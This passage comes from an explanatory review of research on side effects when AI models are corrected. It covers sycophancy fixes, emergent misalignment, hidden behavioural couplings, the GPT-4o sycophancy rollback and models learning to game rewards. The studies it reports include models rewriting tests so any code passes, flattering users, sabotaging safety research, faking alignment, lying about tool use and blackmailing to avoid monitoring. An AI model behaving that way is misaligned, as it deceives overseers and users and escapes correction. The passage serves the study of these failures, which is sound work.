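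The number of tests mattered too. In a separate trial, the automated researchers worked on prompt injection with only one test to improve. They closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test, but made one of the other two prompt-injection tests worse and improved the other by only 2 per cent. A fix can also worsen the behaviour it targets. In the main experiment, one low-scoring method for reducing deception raised the deception rating from 7.5 to 8.1.

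Human researchers also struggled to get a correction right on the first attempt. Chen and colleagues paid 28 of them to propose methods for seven of the faults, but didn't let them revise their proposals after seeing results. For three of the seven faults, no proposal both passed the capability check and improved every test. This is weak evidence of how skilled the researchers were, since the automated system could try about 150 methods for each fault and keep the best. But it suggests that developers shouldn't expect an untested correction to fix a fault fully without reducing the model's capabilities.

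The main experiment measured only knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so the corrections may have harmed other abilities. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They did try the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, where the winning method used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in their audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, and passed their checks for side effects.

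### A second automated system, with mixed results

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a similar system built in the same fellowship programme. The system starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates other requests that might provoke it, and pairs them with similar but harmless requests. For sycophancy, the harmless cases were conversations in which the user was right and the model was wrong. Without them, the model could have passed by never changing its answer.

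The system then mixes these examples with ordinary training data and adjusts the proportions after each trial. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, it cut sycophancy on an existing test from 68 to 42 per cent. Scores on two sets of difficult exam questions changed by less than the margin of error, from 52.9 to 52.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 31.5 to 33.5 on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a general test of instruction-following, which is where Chen and colleagues found the most consistent drop.

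The corrected model was sycophantic 5.3 per cent of the time on test cases that the system had written itself and set aside, compared with 42 per cent on the outside test. The outside test may be harder, but the difference is large. A developer who relied on the system's own cases could easily have mistaken an incomplete fix for a nearly complete one.

Training settings that are safe for one model can badly damage another. When Zhang and colleagues applied settings chosen for Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B, its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46 to 12 per cent, close to random guessing, since most questions have ten options. The automated system avoided this by using ordinary data for 85 per cent of the training, but it then reduced sycophancy by only a little over 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on examples that other researchers had written to reduce sycophancy, but this made it more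 sycophantic.

### When researchers train bad behaviour on purpose

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

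They called this emergent misalignment, because narrow training had made the model behave badly in general. In one control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. A model trained this way gave almost no disturbing answers. Since the code was equally insecure in both versions, the effect must depend partly on what the answers imply about whoever is giving them.

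Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, attribute the effect to a model's character, meaning a lasting tendency that affects how it responds to many kinds of request. On this view, a model trained on secretly harmful code learns to act like someone who harms people, in other ways as well as by writing insecure code.

To test this, Su and colleagues had GPT-5 write thousands of answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the manner of an evil assistant, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on advice that was merely wrong. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical.

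Fine-tuning on evil answers made the models much more misaligned but left their MMLU scores almost unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on wrong advice lowered the scores and had almost no effect on misalignment. A model can therefore keep its knowledge while its intentions, as far as its answers reveal them, change greatly.

Su and colleagues also trained some models to be sycophantic and others to make things up. They then sent each model harmful requests worded to suit its trained character. The original models gave usable harmful instructions at most 1 per cent of the time, while the retrained models did so 45 to 81 per cent of the time. The figures for the sycophantic models were 45 and 56 per cent, which suggests that even a trait without open malice can weaken a model's refusals.

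The comparison between evil and wrong advice is less informative than it looks because the evil answers displayed the same malice that the researchers later measured, so their stronger effect isn't surprising. Training that pushed a model's internal activity further in an "evil" direction also produced more evil answers. This fits the explanation, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

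The character explanation could account for the warmth results, since people who are eager to comfort others may also be reluctant to contradict them. This is plausible but not established. If it is right, the side effects of a correction depend on what sort of person would behave in the corrected way. Misalignment can also arise without bad examples, when a model learns to hack its reward.

### Links that stay hidden until later training

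In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) investigated how two behaviours become linked. They define a behavioural coupling as a relationship in which fine-tuning a model to do one thing also makes it do another. They created couplings deliberately so that they would know where each one came from.

Hahm and colleagues invented three characters, each with two unrelated habits. A separate AI model wrote 1,000 documents about each character, in styles such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and novels. They mixed these documents with ordinary web pages and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the text, as in pre-training.

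They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only one of the character's habits. For example, a character called Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The fine-tuning examples contained the duck-like explanations but nothing about friendship. Finally, they asked ten questions designed to reveal the omitted habit, sampled ten answers to each and had another model judge the answers.

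Neither reading the documents nor fine-tuning on its own was enough to produce the second habit, but models that had read the documents and were then fine-tuned showed it in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model. One model, fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck, began urging users to let their friendships fade. Another, fine-tuned only to be interested in quantum mechanics, said it wanted to subjugate humanity.

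The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a similar but different habit, such as a preference for eagles instead of owls, the hidden habit appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after the matching fine-tuning. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model several times without trouble and still trigger the coupling the next time.

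Couplings between habits also combined. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second set of characters, each with one of the hidden habits and a new third habit. Ducky's counterpart discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and rubber-duck explanations, yet fine-tuning the model on the explanations made it recommend whisky.

| Character | Habit in the fine-tuning | Hidden habit | Hidden habit after an instruction alone | Third habit after fine-tuning |
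|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 100% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 71% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 45% | 64% |

The fourth column gives Qwen's results when the researchers instructed the model to adopt the first habit instead of fine-tuning it. Instructing a model takes much less compute than training it, so developers could use instructions to look for couplings in advance. Correcting a model by rewriting its standing instructions could trigger a coupling in the same way.

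The hidden habits are more like the pump's worn bearing than the cracked panel, because the link was already in the model and fine-tuning exposed it. That makes them closer to an unmasked fault than a new failure mode. The combined couplings resemble change propagation through an intermediate part, except that the connection ran through two separate sets of documents. A model's real training data contains far more documents than anyone could read.

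Hahm and colleagues also blocked the couplings. Before the fine-tuning, they trained each model to make the hidden habit less likely, and the habit then never appeared in their tests. This method works only if the habit is known in advance.

The experiment shows that couplings can form, but it probably exaggerates how easily they do. The documents described little except the two habits and presented the link between them as fact. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree, which may partly explain why training on eagles had so little effect. Ordinary text rarely emphasises a link between two behaviours this much. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings like these arise from realistic training data.

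Fine-tuning a model to fix one behaviour could damage another if the two are linked in its training text. Suppose that people in that text who refuse to flatter others are also often unkind. Fine-tuning the model to stop flattering users might then make it unkind too, even if every example in the fine-tuning data was polite.

### Do smaller updates do less damage?

If side effects come from changing weights that other behaviours use, changing the weights less should cause fewer of them. One popular way to limit the change is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights W alone and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables of numbers, A and B:

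new weights = W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scale. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. If A and B have 16 rows and columns respectively, LoRA adjusts 128,000.

Shi and colleagues compared LoRA and replay in experiments on factual training. LoRA, which limits how much a model can change, halved the average decline on the general tests from 28.1 to 13.7 points. But the models gained only 5.1 points on questions about the new facts, compared with 15.2 under ordinary fine-tuning. Models therefore lost 1.8 points of general ability for each point gained with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 with LoRA. With replay, which controls what changes, they lost only 0.16.

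Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) argue in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* for very small updates to large models. Their employer, Abacus.AI, fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-weight model from NVIDIA. The model was good at programming but sometimes repeated a failed step or declared a task finished when it wasn't. They trained it to imitate successful actions, such as running a test before submitting, and penalised changes in its reasoning.

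Fine-tuning changed the released model's adapted weights by about 0.003 per cent overall. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing computer commands, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. Sandha and colleagues report that its reasoning, instruction-following and other general abilities didn't get worse. Among four versions saved during training, those whose weights had changed more solved fewer tasks.

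This is weak evidence that larger updates do more damage to other behaviours. It comes from only four versions from one training run, and the tasks they failed were of the type the training was meant to improve. The researchers also chose which version to release by testing on part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so its score there isn't a held-out result. Still, the finding agrees in one respect with the factual training experiments, where LoRA's smaller changes came with smaller losses.

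Rounding can also erase a very small update. Computers store each weight with limited precision, and in the format used for the main release, a weight has to change by about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent before the stored value changes. Most of the changes were much smaller than that. Rounding removed about two thirds of the update in that format, and would have removed 93 per cent in a more compressed one. When Sandha and colleagues used ordinary LoRA and rounded the weights afterwards, most of the improvement vanished. They avoided this by also rounding during training, so that the update was trained on the same rounded weights they would release.

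Developers who test a correction before rounding the model's weights may be testing a different model from the one users get. A factory has the same problem when it tests carefully made prototypes but sells products that differ from them.

### How likely are side effects, and how large?

Of the attempts by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers on the two larger models, 21 per cent for one model and 40 per cent for the other failed at least one check, nearly always because the model refused too much. These rates aren't directly comparable with the lower estimate for software, where between one in 25 and one in six fixes introduces a new fault. The software figures describe released fixes, while these attempts were drafts, many of them meant to raise the score as much as possible. Nobody has published a comparable rate for corrections in released AI models.

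Without any protection against side effects, fine-tuning lowered the small models' scores by about 35 points on tests that required written answers, and warmth training raised error rates by 10 to 30 points. When researchers used replay or mixed in ordinary data, and checked for damage, most losses were below 5 points, although instruction-following fell by up to 12. Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the figures may not apply to them.

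Damage is most likely when the new examples differ from the model's usual answers in ways unrelated to the correction, such as length. It is also likely when the model can satisfy the correction with a crude habit, such as refusing everything or always disagreeing. Training examples that show when not to apply the correction help prevent this. Damage is harder to prevent when the corrected behaviour is linked to something no one has thought of. Researchers are working on ways to predict such effects before training.

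Even a modest side effect can outweigh a successful correction if it affects more conversations. Suppose users insist on a false belief in 200 of every 10,000 conversations with a chatbot, and a correction reduces how often it gives in from 68 to 42 per cent, as A3 did on the outside test. That prevents 52 bad answers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations include precise instructions, and the correction makes the chatbot 10 percentage points worse at following them, it adds 100 failures. The correction is worth making only if giving in to a false belief does, on average, at least about twice as much harm as ignoring an instruction. That may well be true for medical questions, but probably not for a chatbot that mostly formats spreadsheets.

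## What happens when the reward is changed?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a change to the reward can alter any behaviour that affects the score, including behaviour the developers never considered. Two reward changes at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had side effects that the company's tests did not detect. Some changes meant to stop reward hacking left much of it in place, while others nearly eliminated it with few drawbacks.

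### How much weight is too much?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw and scores 1.0 on the developers' main reward, which measures accuracy and usefulness. A flattering answer praises the plan, adds some sensible advice and scores 0.7. The developers then decide to reward user approval as well, because users notice some mistakes that the main reward misses. The honest answer scores 0.3 for approval and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has weight w, the total rewards are

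honest: 1.0 + 0.3w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5.

Flattery becomes more common well before that. Developers often subtract a penalty of β × drift from the reward, where β sets how much drift from the original model matters. Here drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all possible answers of p × ln(p / p₀), where p₀ is an answer's original probability and p its new one. With this penalty, the best trade-off isn't to give the higher-scoring answer every time. If training reaches the best trade-off, then

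odds of honesty = starting odds × e^((honest reward − flattering reward) / β)

With β = 0.1, and two answers that were equally likely at the start, the results are:

| Weight of approval | Odds, honest to flattering | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20:1 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 4.5:1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.55:1 | 65% |

At a weight of 0.25, the honest answer still scores higher, but the model flatters almost four times as often as it did without the approval reward. A smaller β makes the change more abrupt. If β is 0.02, the odds favour honesty by 20:1 at a weight of 0.4 and flattery by 20:1 at 0.6, so a test at 0.4 would give little warning of the reversal.

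### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

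The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change.

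Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The business-plan example shows how that can happen. Suppose developers add two new rewards, each with a weight of 0.3, and both favour flattery as strongly as user approval does. With either one alone, the odds are 3.3:1 in favour of the honest answer, but with both they are 1.8:1 in favour of the flattering one. Westland had a similar problem when a helicopter's fuselage could carry a new seat or a new sensor but not both.

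OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but its tests weren't suited to finding this fault. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It released the update on the strength of those results and later said this was the wrong decision.

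OpenAI judges trials with users partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, which means this trial wasn't a held-out evaluation. A model that has learned to flatter people will tend to get better ratings from them, so the fault could easily appear as an improvement, and a larger trial would only have made that wrong result look more certain.

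By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release checks. GPT-4o had already been somewhat sycophantic, so the update made an existing failure mode more common.

### The goblins

Another of OpenAI's reward changes had a mostly harmless side effect. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

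ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as common, per response, with Nerdy as without it.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, but which also unintentionally favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems.

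OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, but the habit spread to answers without those instructions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings, though they started at a much lower level in answers without the instructions.

The habit also spread to GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of the creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5.

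OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it had to add an instruction against goblins to Codex, its programming tool. Debian had a similar problem when it restored the missing line of code, because weak keys people had already generated remained in use.

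Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced this kind of spread in two small models. They fine-tuned each model on answers containing the word "goblin", always with the same standing instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of answers with that instruction and 51 per cent with others.

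The habit generally spread less when the training instruction changed the model's internal activity more, compared with having no instruction. After training with one of three less ordinary instructions, goblins were on average 63.5 percentage points more common with that instruction than with others, but the gap was only 4.8 points if the model had already learned the habit without an instruction. This fits OpenAI's account, since reused answers could have made the habit part of the model's general behaviour. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples instead of a reward, so they reproduced its spread but not its origin.

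OpenAI updated GPT-4o to improve its personality and introduced the Nerdy reward to add a new style to ChatGPT. Neither change was a repair, and both had side effects. They show how a reward change can go wrong, but not how often corrective ones do.

### Closing one loophole after another

When a model exploits a gap in its reward, the obvious correction is to close the gap. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone keeps closing these gaps. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they started with real regulations and removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. A model with 30 billion weights proposed plans to earn the highest score under the rules, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model simulated each plan's outcome and scored it.

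One rule system rewarded travellers for reaching their destination cheaply. The model's solution was to buy a ticket to a city further on, which can cost less than a ticket to the destination, and leave when the flight connected there. The traveller would take only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final city.

Each time a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a rule forbidding that trick, called a patch, and showed it to the model in the next round. A plan that broke a patch received no reward. In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the model found loopholes matching an average of 61 per cent of the real amendments. Liu and colleagues then extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 for five of these systems.

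| Rules | Different loopholes found | Patches added |
|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 |

The model found 219 loopholes despite 198 patches. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the same trick but described it in language that seemed to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

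The counts understate how useful the patches were. In all five systems, the highest-scoring plan appeared by round 50, and later loopholes scored lower. The patches may therefore have removed the highest-scoring loopholes, although scores can also fall for other reasons, such as a model getting worse at planning.

A patch that stops only one wording of a trick is an incomplete fix. If the model then turns to a different loophole that was in the rules from the start, the patch has unmasked a fault. A failure mode is new only if the patch itself created the loophole, and Liu and colleagues didn't count those cases separately.

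Adding something to a reward can create new loopholes. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added component gives the model something else to exploit. For example, a bonus for explaining every step of a calculation could lead a model to add pointless steps.

When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes in the simulations by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found most of the same ones. They also tried several ways to restrict training in three of the systems, where the model normally found loopholes matching 70 per cent of the real amendments. The most effective method lowered this to 57 per cent by making the model's answers less random, but it also reduced the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

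These results come from simulations, and an AI model judged whether each plan matched a real loophole. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of the 100 cases checked. A model also wrote the patches, and Liu and colleagues didn't test patches from human experts, who might have addressed the underlying mechanisms better.

### Hacking that stops and returns

A fall in reward hacking can be temporary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though nobody suggested it.

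Both models went through three phases. For about the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests still checked their programs, which failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with commands that only printed a message, so any program passed. The pattern appeared in all five training runs of each model.

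The models returned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned so little reward. A model that solves one problem in ten averages 0.8 points if all its programs compile, while one that always fakes the tests gets 3.5. Wu and Tang checked this explanation in two ways. On easier problems, the stronger model kept working honestly, but the weaker one still returned to hacking. When they limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner.

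Hacking returned in this experiment without anyone trying to correct the models, so its return wasn't a side effect of a fix. But the experiment shows how developers could misjudge a fix. If they had added a penalty at step 10 and checked the model at step 20, they could easily have credited the penalty with a fall in hacking that would have happened anyway. To avoid this mistake, they need to compare corrected and uncorrected training over the same number of steps, and continue long enough for the hacking to return.

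*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in simple simulated worlds, where models settled on strategies that earned a good reward before they had found safe ones. Its results suggest that standard methods for making a model try more options, or for working out which actions earned the reward, may not be enough to solve this.

### Good behaviour in chat only

Reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour, much as fine-tuning on insecure code did. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks that Anthropic used in its own reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack these tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims.

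The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which uses requests like those in a normal chat. Afterwards, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, in which a model takes actions such as editing files. Developers who tested only conversations would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

OpenAI's models showed a similar difference between tests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini to hack rewards. Both scored 0 per cent for misalignment on the main test but did worse on tests of lying about tool use and sabotaging oversight. The GPT-4o version also invented more facts.

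*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that any of three remedies worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, or using a method called inoculation prompting.

### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, then remove the instruction when they use the model. This changes what the model learns from being rewarded. A model rewarded for hacking tests may learn to break rules in general, but if the instruction allows the hacking, the model is doing what it was told.

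Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) tested inoculation on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a model could pass only by cheating. They then measured wider misbehaviour, including whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being monitored or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Learning to hack made the model clearly more misaligned when it was trained without inoculation. The inoculated model still hacked, but its misalignment was about as low as in models that had never learned to hack.

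The researchers also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when someone argued against it. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that had received neither the documents nor the instruction.

| Training | Misalignment score in each run |
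|---|---|
| Learned to hack without inoculation | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Learned to hack after reading the documents | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The attempted correction therefore made the problem worse, although the model's statements suggested it had worked. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misbehaviour. They used only one model and four or five runs of each kind, so their explanation is less certain than the result.

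Other researchers have had less success with inoculation prompting. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used open models to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. Jose and Stastny report that they found no measurable benefit from inoculation. But a reply in the comments on Golechha and colleagues' post accepts that the models rarely misbehaved and the error bars were fairly wide, so these results can't settle the question.

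Results also differ on whether the hacking itself stops when developers remove the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked nearly all the time in training but almost never afterwards. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way still hacked 23 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on its instructions. Developers who use the method therefore have to test for both the hacking and the wider misbehaviour.

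Teaching a model not to cheat before training it on tasks it can exploit doesn't reliably prevent hacking either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the model gpt-oss-20b to follow five written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for passing programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It still learned to hack the programming tests, and an extra reward for following the rules during this training didn't help. The earlier training did have some lasting benefit, because the model still cheated less often on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule than a model that hadn't been taught the rules.

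### Which remedies worked, and what did they cost?

Zhao and colleagues achieved one of the best results with a method similar to replay. While a model learned programming under one instruction, they penalised it for changing how it answered without that instruction. They call this *persona-preserving regularisation*. They compared it with other methods on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and tested each version with four different instructions. Averaged over those instructions, the results were:

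| Training | Problems solved | Answers that hacked the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| With an ordinary drift penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The ordinary drift penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented more than four-fifths of the model's improvement. Persona-preserving regularisation kept all of the improvement, and the hacking rate never exceeded 0.2 per cent with any of the four instructions. It worked even with the training instruction, where the extra penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra penalty made the model less likely to try hacking at all, so reinforcement learning had little hacking to reward.

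That explanation would also account for a limitation. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of hacking, the same kind of method mostly confined the hacking to the training instruction but didn't remove it. The best version hacked 85 per cent of the time with that instruction and 9 per cent with others. The method may therefore do little for a model that already hacks often. The reinforcement-learning results also come from one small model and one easily recognised way of cheating.

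Wu and Tang instead reduced the reward for an answer when the model's internal activity suggested a shortcut. To learn what that activity looked like, they compared the model's internal activity on 60 pairs of sentences about everyday tasks, with one sentence in each pair describing gaming a measure and the other describing doing the job properly. During training, they scored each answer by how closely the model's activity resembled its activity on the first kind of sentence. At the setting they chose, an answer that scored one standard deviation above average had its reward cut from 3.5 to −1.6.

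The correction cut hacking from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent in one model and from 78.9 to 15.1 per cent in the other. The models also learned more, since faking the tests now earned them less reward. The stronger model solved 12.0 per cent of new problems, compared with 1.2 per cent without the correction. In a simpler method, another AI model penalised answers that looked like cheating. This reduced the stronger model's hacking to 31.6 per cent and let it solve 8.1 per cent of new problems. Penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to conceal it, according to earlier research cited by Khursheed and colleagues.

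The most effective remedy in Wu and Tang's experiments was to stop the models from rewriting the tests during training. The stronger model then solved 15.2 per cent of new problems, more than with any of the penalties. When Wu and Tang later gave it the chance to rewrite the tests, it did so only 2.5 per cent of the time. They point out that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than changing how the model learns. The makers of the Monostrut heart valve took a similar approach when they eliminated the weld instead of trying to make every weld perfect.

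Developers can't always remove the opportunity to cheat so completely. They can lock a file of tests, but they can't stop a model from influencing a user's opinion of an answer, and the simulated regulations had too many gaps to patch. For rewards like these, developers have to combine several imperfect remedies and keep checking for hacking after it seems to have stopped.

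## Do repeated training runs vary as manufactured parts do?

Repeated training runs vary, and one run can have a fault that another run of the same recipe lacks, much as some production batches of Björk-Shiley heart valves broke more often than others. But a developer usually releases a single run, so a fault in its weights reaches every user. Copies of those weights can still behave differently because companies compress them and run them on different chips and software.

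### Equal scores, different models

A training recipe consists of the data, the starting model and the settings. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

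Researchers trained an image-recognition model 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs the models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones, so a developer couldn't have found the best model for pixelated photographs by picking the one with the highest standard score. The runs varied much less on some other tests. With altered brightness, for example, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

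D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, and the versions differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgements correlated closely with people's (0.87 to 0.90), but gender stereotypes about jobs influenced some versions much more than others. The correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

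### How much does safety vary between runs?

Repeated training runs of one recipe usually change a model in the same direction, but by different amounts. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two sets of harmless questions and answers, five times for each combination. Every combination made the model substantially more likely to fulfil harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73 per cent of 440 such requests and the model from another fulfilled 82 per cent. Chance in how the models worded their answers probably caused some of that gap, because repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

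In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour that can follow training on secretly insecure code. They trained 12 open models with two random seeds each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one and seven with neither.

The three mixed results are less erratic than they sound, because a significance threshold can make results that differ only in degree seem contradictory. Compared with versions trained on secure code, Llama-3.1-70B became 1.0 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.1 points worse with the other. Both runs got worse, but only the second difference was statistically significant.

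It also matters when a developer stops training. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but with the other, the last safe checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) came at step 12. A developer who stopped both runs at step 20 would have got a safe model from the first and probably a misaligned one from the second.

Reward hacking also starts at different times in different runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) defined its onset in *SimHack* as the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers hack the reward. They ran each of eight recipes ten times on programming problems. The median onset of five runs predicted the median of the other five with an average error of 24 per cent. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model was off by only 11 per cent, so a developer may learn more from many runs of a small model than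 from a few runs of a large one. The pattern of hacking can vary less between runs than its timing. In Wu and Tang's experiments, each model stopped hacking and later started again in all five of its runs.

Some evidence also suggests that runs don't differ much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how quickly a model learned during one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no run that learned the task as well as the others and stayed clearly better aligned.

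Misalignment rates are an imprecise measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use a small set of questions, and that the rates depend on those questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so two training runs with equal scores may still have different faults.

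### The base model as a production batch

Fine-tuned models inherit much of their behaviour from the pre-training run they start from. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with three models pre-trained on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They then sent each model about 3,200 disguised harmful requests, 20 times each, and measured how often it failed to refuse each one.

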